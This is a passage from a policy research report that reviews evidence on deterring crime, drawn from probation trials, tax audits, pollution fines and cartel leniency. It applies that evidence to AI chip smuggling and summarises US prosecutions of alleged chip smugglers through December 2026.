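The speed of punishment, or celerity, has been studied less than its certainty or severity, partly because it is hard to measure. The best-known test began in Hawaii, where Judge Steven Alm wanted to change how the courts handled drug users on probation. According to the Association of Prosecuting Attorneys' *HAWAII HOPE Guide*, officials running ordinary probation test for drugs too seldom, the results come back slowly, and most violations have no consequence. When a sanction does come, it may be months or even years in prison. This resembles the combination of a low probability and a heavy penalty that looks cheap in Becker's model.

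Alm's programme, Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), did the opposite. Each probationer received a clear warning, and every lapse quickly led to a sanction, typically a short jail stay. The pilot began in October 2004 and grew to more than 1,500 people, about one in six felony probationers on Oahu, according to *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009).

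Hawken and Kleiman compared HOPE with ordinary probation in a one-year randomised trial. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that the HOPE group had 55% fewer new arrests, 72% fewer positive drug tests and 61% fewer missed appointments. NIJ reported that courts sentenced HOPE probationers to an average of 138 days of incarceration, compared with 267 days for those on ordinary probation. For probation violations alone, the two groups spent about the same number of days in jail, but the HOPE group served them in shorter, more frequent terms.

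These results made HOPE famous, and by 2015 similar programmes had started in 28 states, according to NIJ's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage*. NIJ and another Justice Department agency had arranged a larger test, which began in 2012 in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. In that test, reported in *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment* (2016), Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers to either HOPE or probation as usual.

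Arrests for new offences were largely similar in the two groups, and HOPE probationers at two of the sites were more likely to have their probation revoked. A separate randomised trial in Delaware also found no reduction in arrests. The researchers rated implementation at the four sites as very good to excellent, so poor delivery does not easily explain the results there. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews social-policy trials, considered the four-site study well conducted and said the programme's wide expansion may have been premature.

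The failure leaves little reason to expect speed alone to have a large effect, though it weakens the case for certainty less. HOPE made punishment more likely for failing a drug test or missing an appointment, but it did not make the police more likely to solve a burglary. The trial therefore shows that strict supervision did not reduce crime generally. Even the original success could not have shown how much speed matters, because the programme made punishment quicker, more likely and milder at the same time.

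### What offenders believe about the risk

A higher chance of arrest can deter only people who believe the chance has risen. *Arrested Development* (Pickett and Roche, 2016) argues that deterrence theory has a serious gap here, because earlier research had failed to show that perceived risk rises and falls with actual risk. It criticizes prominent reviews for dismissing that research on methodological grounds.

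Surveys find that people who think they are likely to be caught break fewer rules. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) reviews this literature and ranks the perceived certainty of punishment as the most important influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. But such surveys often cannot show whether fear of punishment keeps people honest or whether honest people assume that the police are competent. They also show little about what a government must do to change people's estimates of their chance of being caught.

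Changes in beliefs about punishment do not always change behaviour. Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young Americans to examine what happened when they became old enough to be tried in adult courts. According to Nagin, young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points on average. There was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

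When the perceived risk of being caught is very low, a small increase may have an unusually large effect. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) attributes this argument to Durlauf and Nagin, who base it on people's tendency to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. The argument could explain why a few extra patrols, or publicity about enforcement, sometimes produce a large response. However, smugglers may instead treat a tiny risk as zero, which would conflict with this argument.

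Some programmes avoid the problem by telling likely offenders directly about the risk. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police summoned members of violent gangs and warned them that one serious act of violence would bring every available legal penalty against the whole group, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. Criminologists call this focused deterrence. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, an updated review of 50 controlled evaluations, nine of them randomised, finds 23% less crime on average in the treated groups or areas than in the comparison groups.

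The estimate covers certainty, severity and direct communication together, so it does not show which of them works. Nagin also notes that later assessments of a much-publicised programme in High Point, North Carolina, found far smaller effects than the early ones. Still, the approach addresses two weaknesses of ordinary enforcement, because the police decide in advance whom to watch and those people know they are being watched.

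### Applying the findings to chip smugglers

A chip broker plans a deal over weeks or months, keeps accounts and expects a large profit. Lee and McCrary's small estimate for teenagers is therefore weak evidence of how the broker would respond to a longer sentence. Someone who can wait months for a Chinese buyer's payment is probably patient enough to care about the difference between two years in prison and five. The Californian and Italian results make it more plausible that such a person would respond, although former prisoners are not typical of people in the server trade. Each added year should still deter less than the one before, since even patient people discount the future somewhat.

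The patrol studies support visible checks at places where smugglers need to act, such as warehouses and freight depots. Inspectors have an easier task in one respect than police guarding cars, which can be stolen in minutes. A server that is supposed to be running in a Malaysian data centre should still be there next month, so an inspector can return to check. The short-lived effect in Fortaleza suggests that the visits would have to continue, and they should be unpredictable.

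But a diverted shipment also resembles fraud, which rose less than robbery when Denmark lost its police. Diversion depends on false paperwork, and an officer on patrol cannot see that an invoice names a false end user. Nagin's doubts about investigation may also apply less to diversion than to burglary, because resellers leave purchase orders, serial numbers and bank transfers that investigators can follow years later. Research on street crime offers almost no evidence of how much such records deter.

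Displacement is likely to be a larger problem for chips than in the hot-spots studies. A car thief who knows one neighbourhood may give up when police patrol it heavily, but a broker with contacts in several countries can send the next order through whichever has the fewest inspections. A fall in diversion through Malaysia could therefore accompany a rise through Thailand. Incapacitation may also work less well. Imprisoning a prolific burglar prevents the burglaries they would have committed, but another dealer can take over an imprisoned broker's customers if the price is still attractive.

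Arrest also harms some people more than others, apart from any legal penalty. Nagin suggests that the certainty of being caught matters so much in ordinary crime partly because an arrest can make someone lose their job and reputation, whatever the court decides. An employee of an American server maker could lose both. Mapping Ignorance makes the converse point that repeat offenders have less to lose because they have already been labelled criminals. A dealer in Shenzhen may lose little standing, and perhaps no customers, from an American indictment.

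Focused deterrence is most plausible for resellers and cloud companies that officials have already identified as risky. An agency could tell them which orders it is watching and what penalties they would face for diverting even one server, but it could not warn a front company that does not yet exist. The elasticities do not transfer directly to any of these groups, because each depends on what the people in the study stood to gain, how likely arrest already was and what punishment they already expected.

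## Evidence from tax, pollution, cartels and trade

People who evade taxes, break pollution limits or fix prices usually plan the offence, expect to profit and leave records behind. This makes them more like chip smugglers than the teenagers and probationers studied in street-crime research are. Some tax offices have also chosen at random whom to warn or audit, which makes the tax evidence more reliable than comparisons between cities.

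### Records that other people keep

A tax office can check an employee's declared wages against the employer's report, but it may have only a plumber's word for cash earnings. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied how much this difference matters among more than 40,000 Danish income-tax filers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

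Danes evaded little tax, except on the small part of their income that no employer, bank or other third party had reported. Many of them may therefore pay in full because cheating would be hard, whether or not they are honest. Auditors are most likely to miss hidden income when no third party has reported it, so the true difference in evasion between the two kinds of income may be even greater.

A value-added tax (VAT) gives businesses a reason to create such records themselves. Each firm pays tax on its sales minus the cost of its supplies, so a baker wants a receipt for flour to lower the bakery's tax bill. That receipt also documents the miller's sale. Someone who buys a loaf has no tax to reduce and little reason to ask for a receipt, so the chain of records stops before this final sale.

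Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, used this break in the records to test the records' effect on 445,734 Chilean firms. The tax authority sent about 102,000 of them, chosen at random, a letter indicating that an audit had become more likely. The letter raised the median VAT payment by 7.6% over the next four months, but the effect disappeared after about 15 months. Letters that appealed to firms' sense of duty, or that contained irrelevant information, produced no comparable increase, so firms were apparently reacting to the threat of an audit. For the smallest firms, Pomeranz estimates that the extra tax was worth up to 24 times the cost of sending the letters, excluding fixed costs.

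Among firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms, the letter raised the share reporting higher consumer sales than a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to other firms, the increase was only 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Pomeranz's explanation is that firms already declared most of their sales to other firms because they knew that customers' receipts made false figures easier for an auditor to catch, so the letter had little left to change. Firms may instead have assumed that the letter was mainly about shop sales. Interviews before the mailing gave no sign of this, but Pomeranz could not test it directly.

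The receipts did not work by themselves, because most Chilean firms kept books that the tax authority saw only during an audit. In a second experiment, the authority picked 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and told a random half of them that an audit was coming. The warned firms' suppliers then paid more VAT than the other firms' suppliers, presumably because the warned firms began to insist on proper receipts or told their suppliers about the audit. The warned firms' customers did not pay more than the other firms' customers. Because of an earthquake and administrative delays, officials audited only about 27% of the firms, but the warned and unwarned firms they audited were similar in most respects.

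VAT receipts are fairly reliable because the buyer gains by overstating the price and the seller by understating it. But a dishonest reseller of AI chips and a front company both want paperwork showing that the servers are staying in Malaysia, so their invoices can agree and still be false. A record is better evidence when it comes from someone who earns nothing from the diversion, such as a bank or, as in the Megaspeed case, an independent data-centre operator.

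### Customs records that disagree

Keeping trade records on both sides of a border does not deter evasion if officials never compare them. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2003) compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Where the Chinese figure was lower, importers had probably hidden goods or understated their value. Each additional percentage point of tax was associated with about 3% more evasion. Importers also declared goods as similar products with lower taxes. Hong Kong's records existed throughout this period but evidently did not deter these importers.

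*Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the paper, adds that evasion rose steeply once the tax rate exceeded the median of 34%. The response was so strong that raising taxes might even have reduced revenue.

In the server trade between Malaysia and China, the shortfall is in the exporter's records instead. An importer evading a tariff has to deceive Chinese customs, but a chip smuggler has more reason to deceive officials in the exporting country.

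Fisman and Wei measured how evasion responds to the gain from it, but not how it responds to penalties or inspections. For chips, the gain comes from the smuggling premium, which is how much more a smuggled chip sells for than its ordinary price. Their result suggests that diversion rises with the premium, but the 3% figure applies to tariffs on ordinary goods and is not an estimate for servers.

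Their method could also help test export-control enforcement directly. Researchers could check whether the gap between Malaysian and Chinese server records shrinks after officials start requiring licences or inspecting data centres, and whether a gap opens in another country's records at the same time. The research on taxes, pollution and cartels doesn't measure the effects of export-control enforcement, so it supports conclusions about chip smugglers only by analogy.

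### Fines and inspections at paper mills

Large American paper mills must report each month how much waste they discharge into rivers, so regulators can learn of a violation without an inspection. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, used these reports to follow 217 mills under 23 state and federal authorities between 1988 and 1996. The mills committed 423 violations. Regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000, and issued 44 formal orders or notices without fines.

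In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across all the mills in the same state. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward conclude that managers watch how the regulator treats other mills and revise their estimate of the risk. Orders and notices had no detectable effect. An additional inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an additional fine.

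This result does not favor severity over certainty, because a new fine made punishment seem likelier to the other mills. Regulators already knew about the violations but had imposed only about one fine for every 18 of them, so a new fine showed that a known violation might actually cost a mill money. Inspections had less to add because regulators did not need them to discover violations. Inspectors also had to discuss their plans with a mill's managers beforehand and could not make purely random visits, so these results are a poor guide to what surprise inspections can do.

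Shimshack and Ward also estimate that a 1% larger fine reduced violations by 0.11%. At that rate, doubling a fine would prevent only about 7% of violations, far fewer than imposing a fine where there was none. But their formula treats a year without a fine as a year with a fine of zero, so much of the estimate comes from comparing years with a fine to years without one. The data also include only 24 fines, so the estimate is weak evidence on whether a $100,000 fine deters more than a $50,000 one.

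The two-thirds figure is also uncertain. Regulators may be most likely to fine a mill after an unusually bad period, when violations would have fallen even without the fine. The statistical model accounts for lasting differences between mills and for violations that persist for a few months, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The mills seem to have reported honestly, since they did not report significantly more violations when an inspector was present. One likely reason is that employees could go to prison for deliberate misreporting, while the company paid the ordinary pollution fines. Heavy personal penalties may therefore have helped produce the records that made modest company fines effective.

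Large companies may react to enforcement differently from small ones. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005) examined air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills from 1979 to 1990 and found that mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. A publicly traded server maker resembles those larger firms much more than a front company does.

A penalty for one official Nvidia reseller could influence other resellers in the same way, because they sell the same products and would soon hear about the case. A warning that BIS never followed up would probably do little. Cutting a reseller off from Nvidia's supply is not a fine either, but the weak effect of orders and notices is less relevant to it because it could put the reseller out of business.

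### Confessions by cartel members

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. Outsiders struggle to prove the agreement, but any member can, so competition authorities offer leniency to members who confess early. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied the American leniency programme using all indictments and information reports from a 20-year period. The Justice Department revised its leniency policy in 1993, about midway through that period.

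Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller inferred what happened to them from changes in the number discovered. If leniency makes discovery likelier, discoveries should jump soon after the policy begins. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level. The statistical tests were consistent with both effects, although a shift in the department's priorities at the same time could also have affected the numbers.

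The European evidence is weaker. Brenner (2009) did not find that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme made collusion harder, but the data ended in 2003, soon after an important revision to the programme.

Leniency for the first cartel member to confess can make heavier fines a stronger deterrent, because they give each member more to gain by confessing before the others. In laboratory games that gave immunity to the first member to report, high fines strongly deterred cartels even when outsiders could not discover them. Without immunity, the probability of detection mattered more.

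This could work for chips too. Suppose the hypothetical broker with a break-even probability of 29% thinks investigators have a 5% chance of stopping his shipment unaided. He would send it. If he also thinks his freight agent has a 30% chance of confessing in time for officials to seize the servers, his total risk rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.70, or about 34%. That is above his break-even probability, so he would not send the shipment.

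The number of people who know about an offence may matter even without a leniency programme. In Pomeranz's experiment, small firms responded more strongly to the audit letters than large ones, which suggests that large firms were evading less. One theory is that fraud is harder to keep secret in a firm with many employees. Also, the employee who decides whether to issue a receipt doesn't keep the tax saved. However, small firms sell more to consumers, and in one of Pomeranz's estimates this accounted for almost two-thirds of the difference in response.

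Smuggling schemes also have several members, but American courts cannot reach many of them. An offer of immunity gives a salesperson in California a strong reason to cooperate, but it gives almost none to a broker in Shenzhen who never travels. Cartels also tend to involve the same firms for years, whereas a front company can disappear after a single order, which leaves its partners less time to inform on each other.

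### Experiments in which severity deterred more

The clearest evidence that harsher penalties deter more than likelier detection comes from laboratory experiments, where researchers can vary the size of a fine and its probability separately. Friesen (2012), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found that raising the fine deterred violations more than an equivalent increase in the probability of having to pay it.

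In the experiment described in Friesen's 2009 working paper, 139 students at the University of Queensland played 30 rounds. In each round, they could pay to comply with a regulation, or save the money and risk an inspection and a fine. Friesen compared rounds in which the expected fine was the same but the chance and size of the fine differed, just as a 20% chance of losing $10 and a 40% chance of losing $5 both have an expected loss of $2. One round, chosen at random, counted towards each student's earnings, which averaged about A$30 for the whole session.

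Friesen also measured the students' attitudes to risk by having them choose between lotteries. About 83% were risk-averse and 4% risk-seeking, so the result agrees with Becker's model.

Criminals may respond to fines and detection differently from students. In an earlier antitrust experiment by Block and Gerety, which Friesen describes, students responded more to larger fines, while prisoners responded more to a higher probability of detection. A test using hypothetical choices found no difference in risk attitudes between the two groups, so a greater liking for risk among prisoners may not explain the result.

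Other experiments gave different results. In one by Murphy and Stranlund, which Friesen also cites, compliance did not change when detection became more likely but the expected penalty stayed the same. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) call the experimental findings on cheating mixed. When participants reported their own scores on a five-minute quiz, harsher punishment made no apparent difference if the chance of a check was only 1%, but more frequent checks reduced cheating.

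Friesen's result is some evidence about executives and salaried staff, who have money and careers to protect and may well be risk-averse. It is weaker evidence about brokers. The students knew the exact odds, and Friesen could always collect the fine. A fined student still kept the money saved by not complying, unlike a smuggler who loses the servers before selling them.

Some field evidence also supports larger penalties. Shimshack and Ward cite Stafford (2002), who compared hazardous-waste violations before and after a rule change that raised the maximum penalty, and found that violations decreased. This is evidence that severity has some effect on companies. But Stafford had no data on the penalties that regulators actually imposed, and other changes in the same years could account for part of the decrease.

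### A review of corporate deterrence

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of ways to deter corporate crime. It sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of several measures. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy had a statistically significant deterrent effect on companies, and that effect was not consistent across types of study and estimate.

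The review therefore gives little support to heavier punishment alone. It does not show that punishment fails, because a small or uneven set of studies can miss a real effect. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), a nonprofit that catalogues such reviews, rates confidence in the review, by Schell-Busey and colleagues, as "Low". *In Search of Donald Campbell*, by the criminologist John Braithwaite (2016), is more favorable, calling the analysis diligent and systematic while acknowledging that the available studies had limits for most of its tests.

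Schell-Busey and colleagues urge researchers to define corporate crime more consistently and to evaluate specific programmes. An average across many kinds of corporate offence may not describe any one of them well. They recommend that regulators combine several measures. They compare this approach with police programmes against gang violence and with responsive regulation, Braithwaite's proposal that a regulator start with persuasion and move to heavier sanctions if a firm does not cooperate. The results from the paper mills are consistent with this advice, since notices without fines had no measurable effect there but an occasional fine made the regulator credible.

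### Choosing between detection and punishment

More detection helps most when the authorities are missing most offences, while more punishment helps most when they know about offences but rarely act. Regulators knew about nearly every violation at the paper mills but seldom imposed a fine, so they could have made fines many times more likely without detecting any more violations. Employers' reports leave so little Danish wage income hidden that a larger fine would have few people to deter. An audit may be the only way to find income that nobody reports.

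Chip smugglers can escape detection, or be detected and still escape punishment. If a quarter of schemes are discovered, as Epoch AI assumes, and the authorities punish half of those, they could double a smuggler's risk of punishment either by discovering half of all schemes or by punishing every scheme they already discover. The second option may be cheaper when the smuggler has an office and a bank account in a cooperative country. It doesn't work against a shell company whose owner is out of reach, so inspections that find the servers before they leave are more effective in that case.

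Getting honest records and confessions from insiders still depends partly on penalties. A freight agent who does not fear prosecution has no reason to confess, and the mills' employees might have reported less honestly without the threat of prison. The same could apply when a smuggler asks a data-centre operator to sign a false statement that 500 servers are in its building. If the signatory could go to prison for it, and an inspector might count the servers the following week, the smuggler would have to offer far more than a modest fee.

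## The prosecutions of AI chip smugglers so far

American prosecutors have brought at least six cases against alleged AI chip smugglers since the summer of 2025. The court papers describe the trade in much more detail than customs statistics can, but most of their claims are still unproven. A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn statement, and an indictment is a formal charge that a grand jury has approved. Only a guilty plea or a conviction establishes guilt, and at most three of the cases have produced one.

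The table gives the position in December 2026. The time to charges runs from the alleged start of the scheme unless it says otherwise.

| Case | Alleged period | Scale | What exposed it | Time to charges | Charges and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Oct 2022 to July 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | Unconfirmed delivery in Singapore | 34 months | Illegal export. One defendant probably **convicted** and sentenced |
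| Hao Global, Texas | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempts | Freight company's information (in part) | About 7 months (to arrest) | Smuggling and illegal export. **Guilty pleas** |
| Gong and Yuan, New York and Virginia | Nov 2023 to late 2025 | Part of the network that Hao Global supplied | Freight company's information, undercover visit | 25 months | Conspiracy to smuggle (Gong) and to break export law (Yuan). **Alleged** |
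| Janford Realtor, Florida | Sept 2023 to Nov 2025 | 400 A100s exported, two later shipments stopped | Unclear | 26 months | Illegal export, smuggling, money laundering. **Alleged** |
| Supermicro, New York | Includes April and May 2025 | $2.5 billion of servers sold, at least $510 million traced to China | Unclear, but BIS had put shipments on hold | At least 10 months | Conspiracies to break export law, smuggle and defraud. One **guilty plea**, the rest **alleged** |
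| EarthMade Computer, California | 2023 to 2024 | Over $300 million of servers | Unclear | At least 33 months | Conspiracy to break export law, smuggling, money-laundering conspiracy. **Alleged** |

### Small American companies as buyers

In August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals who ran ALX Solutions, a small firm near Los Angeles that allegedly began shipping chips in October 2022, the month the controls started. According to the complaint, an American export-control officer in Singapore could not confirm that one large order had arrived there, and the supposed buyer was not at its listed address. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved about 1,600 H100s in total.

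In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The defendant was probably one of the two ALX defendants, because the same prosecutors' office handled both cases.

The Texas case is the best documented. Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China to pay for the chips. KEDT (2025) reports that agents arrested Hsu in May 2025 and that Hao Global was a shell with almost no assets.

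A company like that can apparently order expensive servers with a customer's money. In January 2025, a firm called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million, according to court documents that The Wire China examined. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. The order was for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s on 300 baseboards, the circuit boards that hold a server's AI chips. The deposit was less than 3% of the price and apparently came from the customer, so losing a shipment would have hurt the customer more than Hsu. He seems to have had much less of his own money at risk than a broker who buys the servers first and looks for a buyer later.

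The $160 million figure probably overstates what reached China. CyberScoop describes it as the value of chips that Hao Global sold to Chinese businesses, but the Justice Department's figure includes attempted exports. Epoch AI, using the plea deal, counts only 1,776 chips that reached China. At about $23,000 a chip, the average price in the Lenovo order, those would be worth roughly $41 million.

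Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities and could receive a shorter sentence in return, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court set sentencing for 18 February 2026, but it is unclear whether it went ahead.

The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that four people used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never sold any real estate, to buy chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. One of the four ran an electronics company in Alabama that supplied the chips. The group allegedly got 400 A100s, an older Nvidia model, into China between October 2024 and January 2025. It then tried to send ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and, separately, 50 H200s, but law enforcement stopped both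 shipments.

A much larger alleged scheme took far longer to reach court. Agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, on 1 October 2026, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with false documents naming permitted users. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, adds that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge to move goods rather than buy them, so a bank might have found these transfers odd.

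Prosecutors announced another case on 25 March 2026 against three defendants, Zheng, Kelly and English. The Daily Signal reports that agents arrested Zheng on 22 March and that the other two surrendered three days later. The court refused Zheng bail.

### The network behind Hao Global

Hsu's chips went into a larger network, which the authorities investigated as Operation Gatekeeper. In *Criminal Complaint*, Commerce Department agent O'Neill (2025) alleges that a Hong Kong logistics company and its partners had been smuggling Nvidia chips out of the United States since at least November 2023. They allegedly used straw purchasers, people who buy on behalf of a hidden customer. The purchasers said the chips were for customers in the United States, or in places where exports needed no licence, such as Taiwan and Thailand.

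The chips then went to American warehouses, where workers replaced the Nvidia labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN", apparently the name of a fake company. Export forms described the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". Fanyue Gong, the owner of a technology company in Brooklyn, allegedly hired the workers. One of them told agents that he got warehouse addresses from Gong through an encrypted group chat with 20 to 30 members. He said he had relabelled boxes four or five times and suspected that "it was not a good thing", because he had seen videos about the export ban.

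On 10 May 2025, agents who were already investigating the network interviewed a representative of the American freight company that handled its pallets. They learned that 14 pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way. Two days later, agents, one of them undercover, went to the warehouse and saw workers changing the labels. The government took the chips to its own building.

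In *Criminal Complaint*, Fox (2025), a second Commerce agent, describes what the network allegedly did next. The intended recipient thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips, and one member of the network offered $1 million to get them back, provided someone could inspect them first. Benlin Yuan, who headed the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing computer-services company, allegedly joined the conspiracy around 21 May and helped organise six inspectors. BIS sent a formal detention notice to a man who said he was the owner's lawyer. Yuan and others then allegedly worked out a false story about the customer to get BIS to release the chips. Yuan's company also stored a separate batch of chips, which later left the country.

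Authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the operation as a whole. Yuan and Gong were in custody when the Justice Department announced the case in December 2025, and the charges against both are allegations.

The $1 million offer suggests how much the goods mattered to these people compared with the legal danger. Even after they knew that BIS had the chips, they allegedly took the further risk of lying to it. The hypothetical broker would behave in roughly the same way, since most of what he could lose was also merchandise.

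### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The largest case concerns servers from Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and an outside broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The prosecutors allege that the three arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company that was passing them on to China.

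The indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, all from April and May 2025. But it says that the company could not have stored or used everything it bought, and that most of the servers went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth was diverted, and estimates that the servers sold contained about 80,000 chips.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, the Southeast Asian company allegedly hid the diversion by faking paperwork and setting up dummy servers for inspectors to see, while workers used hair dryers to remove serial numbers. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. The terms of the agreement are not public. Liaw denies the charges.

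A new indictment in December replaced the first and added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. It also linked the case to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose missing chips Nvidia had tried to find. The defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The indictment appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially connected the company to smuggling, Oreskovic writes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). Shao allegedly paid for servers and coordinated their shipment to China. The charges against him involve more than 1,000 servers, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia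 servers* (2026).

Megaspeed itself is not a defendant and has denied smuggling. The charges do not accuse Nvidia either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in early December that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list, reportedly because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. Huang also testified that diversion is hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happens at the level of a "customer's customer's customer".

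The December charges suggest that Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling may count some chips twice. In April, Epoch AI thought that Megaspeed and the unnamed Southeast Asian company were different firms, and that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and another server maker, so it added both sets of chips to its total of alleged diversions. The two sets may still be separate, but they overlap if some of Megaspeed's missing chips were in Supermicro servers that the defendants sold.

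Only some of the defendants are likely to face a judge soon. Liaw is an American citizen awaiting trial, Chang is still at large, and the Justice Department calls Shao a fugitive, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). One of Shao's companies allegedly develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. If Shao stays in China, the indictment may have little effect on him.

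### Fraud charges in Singapore

In February 2025, Singapore used its own fraud law to charge three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the machines. Besides Megaspeed, Epoch AI's database lists a man named Li Ming, with about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million, and the cloud company Aperia, with about 10,000 worth $250 million. Epoch AI treats both entries as allegations of diversion, not as proof that the chips reached China.

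The alleged offence is lying to a supplier, so a Singaporean court can try it without enforcing an American export rule. A prosecutor elsewhere in the region could use the same approach against a front company that signs a false statement about where servers will go. The approach would not work if the supplier knew the truth, as prosecutors say some people at Supermicro did.

### What exposed the schemes

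People who handled the goods gave investigators much of the evidence in the Gatekeeper cases. The freight company's representative supplied delivery orders, photographs of opened boxes and details that helped agents identify the workers. One worker talked to agents after his arrest on an immigration charge. An employee of Yuan's company also agreed to provide information, and Fox says this witness was not doing so for money or leniency. None of these people needed to understand the whole scheme. The freight company's orders normally gave only the weight, size and number of pallets, and its representative noticed the Nvidia products only by being in the warehouse when the workers opened the boxes.

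These witnesses' accounts support the idea that a scheme becomes riskier as more people learn about it. A group chat with 20 to 30 members has many possible informants. But the agents were already investigating when they interviewed the freight company, and the complaints do not explain what first led them to the network. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how the authorities found the pallets but weaker evidence of how they first detect a smuggling ring.

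Inspections have a mixed record. The officer's failure to confirm the ALX delivery helped investigators, and Megaspeed lost its supply from Nvidia because it refused to open boxes. In the Supermicro case, the dummy servers were allegedly meant to help the company pass American inspections. An inspector who only counts machines can miss a large diversion. Epoch AI also cites a broker calling himself William, whose $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still includes the order in its list of smuggled chips.

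BIS appears to have suspected the Supermicro scheme long before the public heard of it. Epoch AI notes that BIS put shipments to the Southeast Asian company on hold well before the indictment. A hold can stop deliveries quickly, without the evidence that a criminal trial requires, but other smugglers cannot learn from it until somebody makes it public.

### Schemes that lasted and schemes that agents stopped

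No scheme in the table ended before its first delivery, as far as the public record shows. Janford came closest to being stopped early. Its completed exports took place over a few months, and the authorities stopped the next two. The 400 A100s that got through had the computing power of only about 126 H100s, so the ten supercomputers and 50 newer chips that agents stopped may well have been worth more to the buyer. The raid on the New Jersey warehouse also kept chips out of China, although the network had allegedly operated for 18 months by then.

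The ALX scheme allegedly lasted almost three years. The EarthMade case was slower still, counting from the offence to the arrest. The last payment that prosecutors describe arrived in October 2024, nearly two years before agents arrested Lui. If the scheme ended in 2024, the arrest came too late to stop any of its shipments. The case could still lead to punishment if a court convicts Lui, recover money and perhaps deter others.

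The size of a scheme did not clearly determine how soon the authorities acted. Hsu's arrest came about seven months after the first exports in the plea, while the larger EarthMade scheme took years to reach an indictment. This may be partly because investigators can arrest someone quickly when they find chips in a warehouse, but may need foreign bank and shipping records to prove what happened to servers that left long ago. In some cases, agents may also wait so that they can identify more of the people involved.

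### Smuggling after the first arrests

News of the Singapore charges did not stop everyone. The $510 million in Supermicro servers allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, two to three months later, and Hsu's scheme continued until May. But these schemes were already under way, and their members might have thought their own methods were safer. They might also have sped up deliveries because they expected stricter enforcement.

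The August 2025 arrests in the ALX case are a later but weak test of deterrence. The Janford conspiracy continued until November 2025, according to the indictment, but its last completed export was in January, and the end date may reflect when the authorities arrested the defendants. Yuan is a clearer example of someone who was not deterred, since he allegedly joined the Gatekeeper network after agents had taken its chips, although members of the network at first thought they were dealing with a thief rather than agents.

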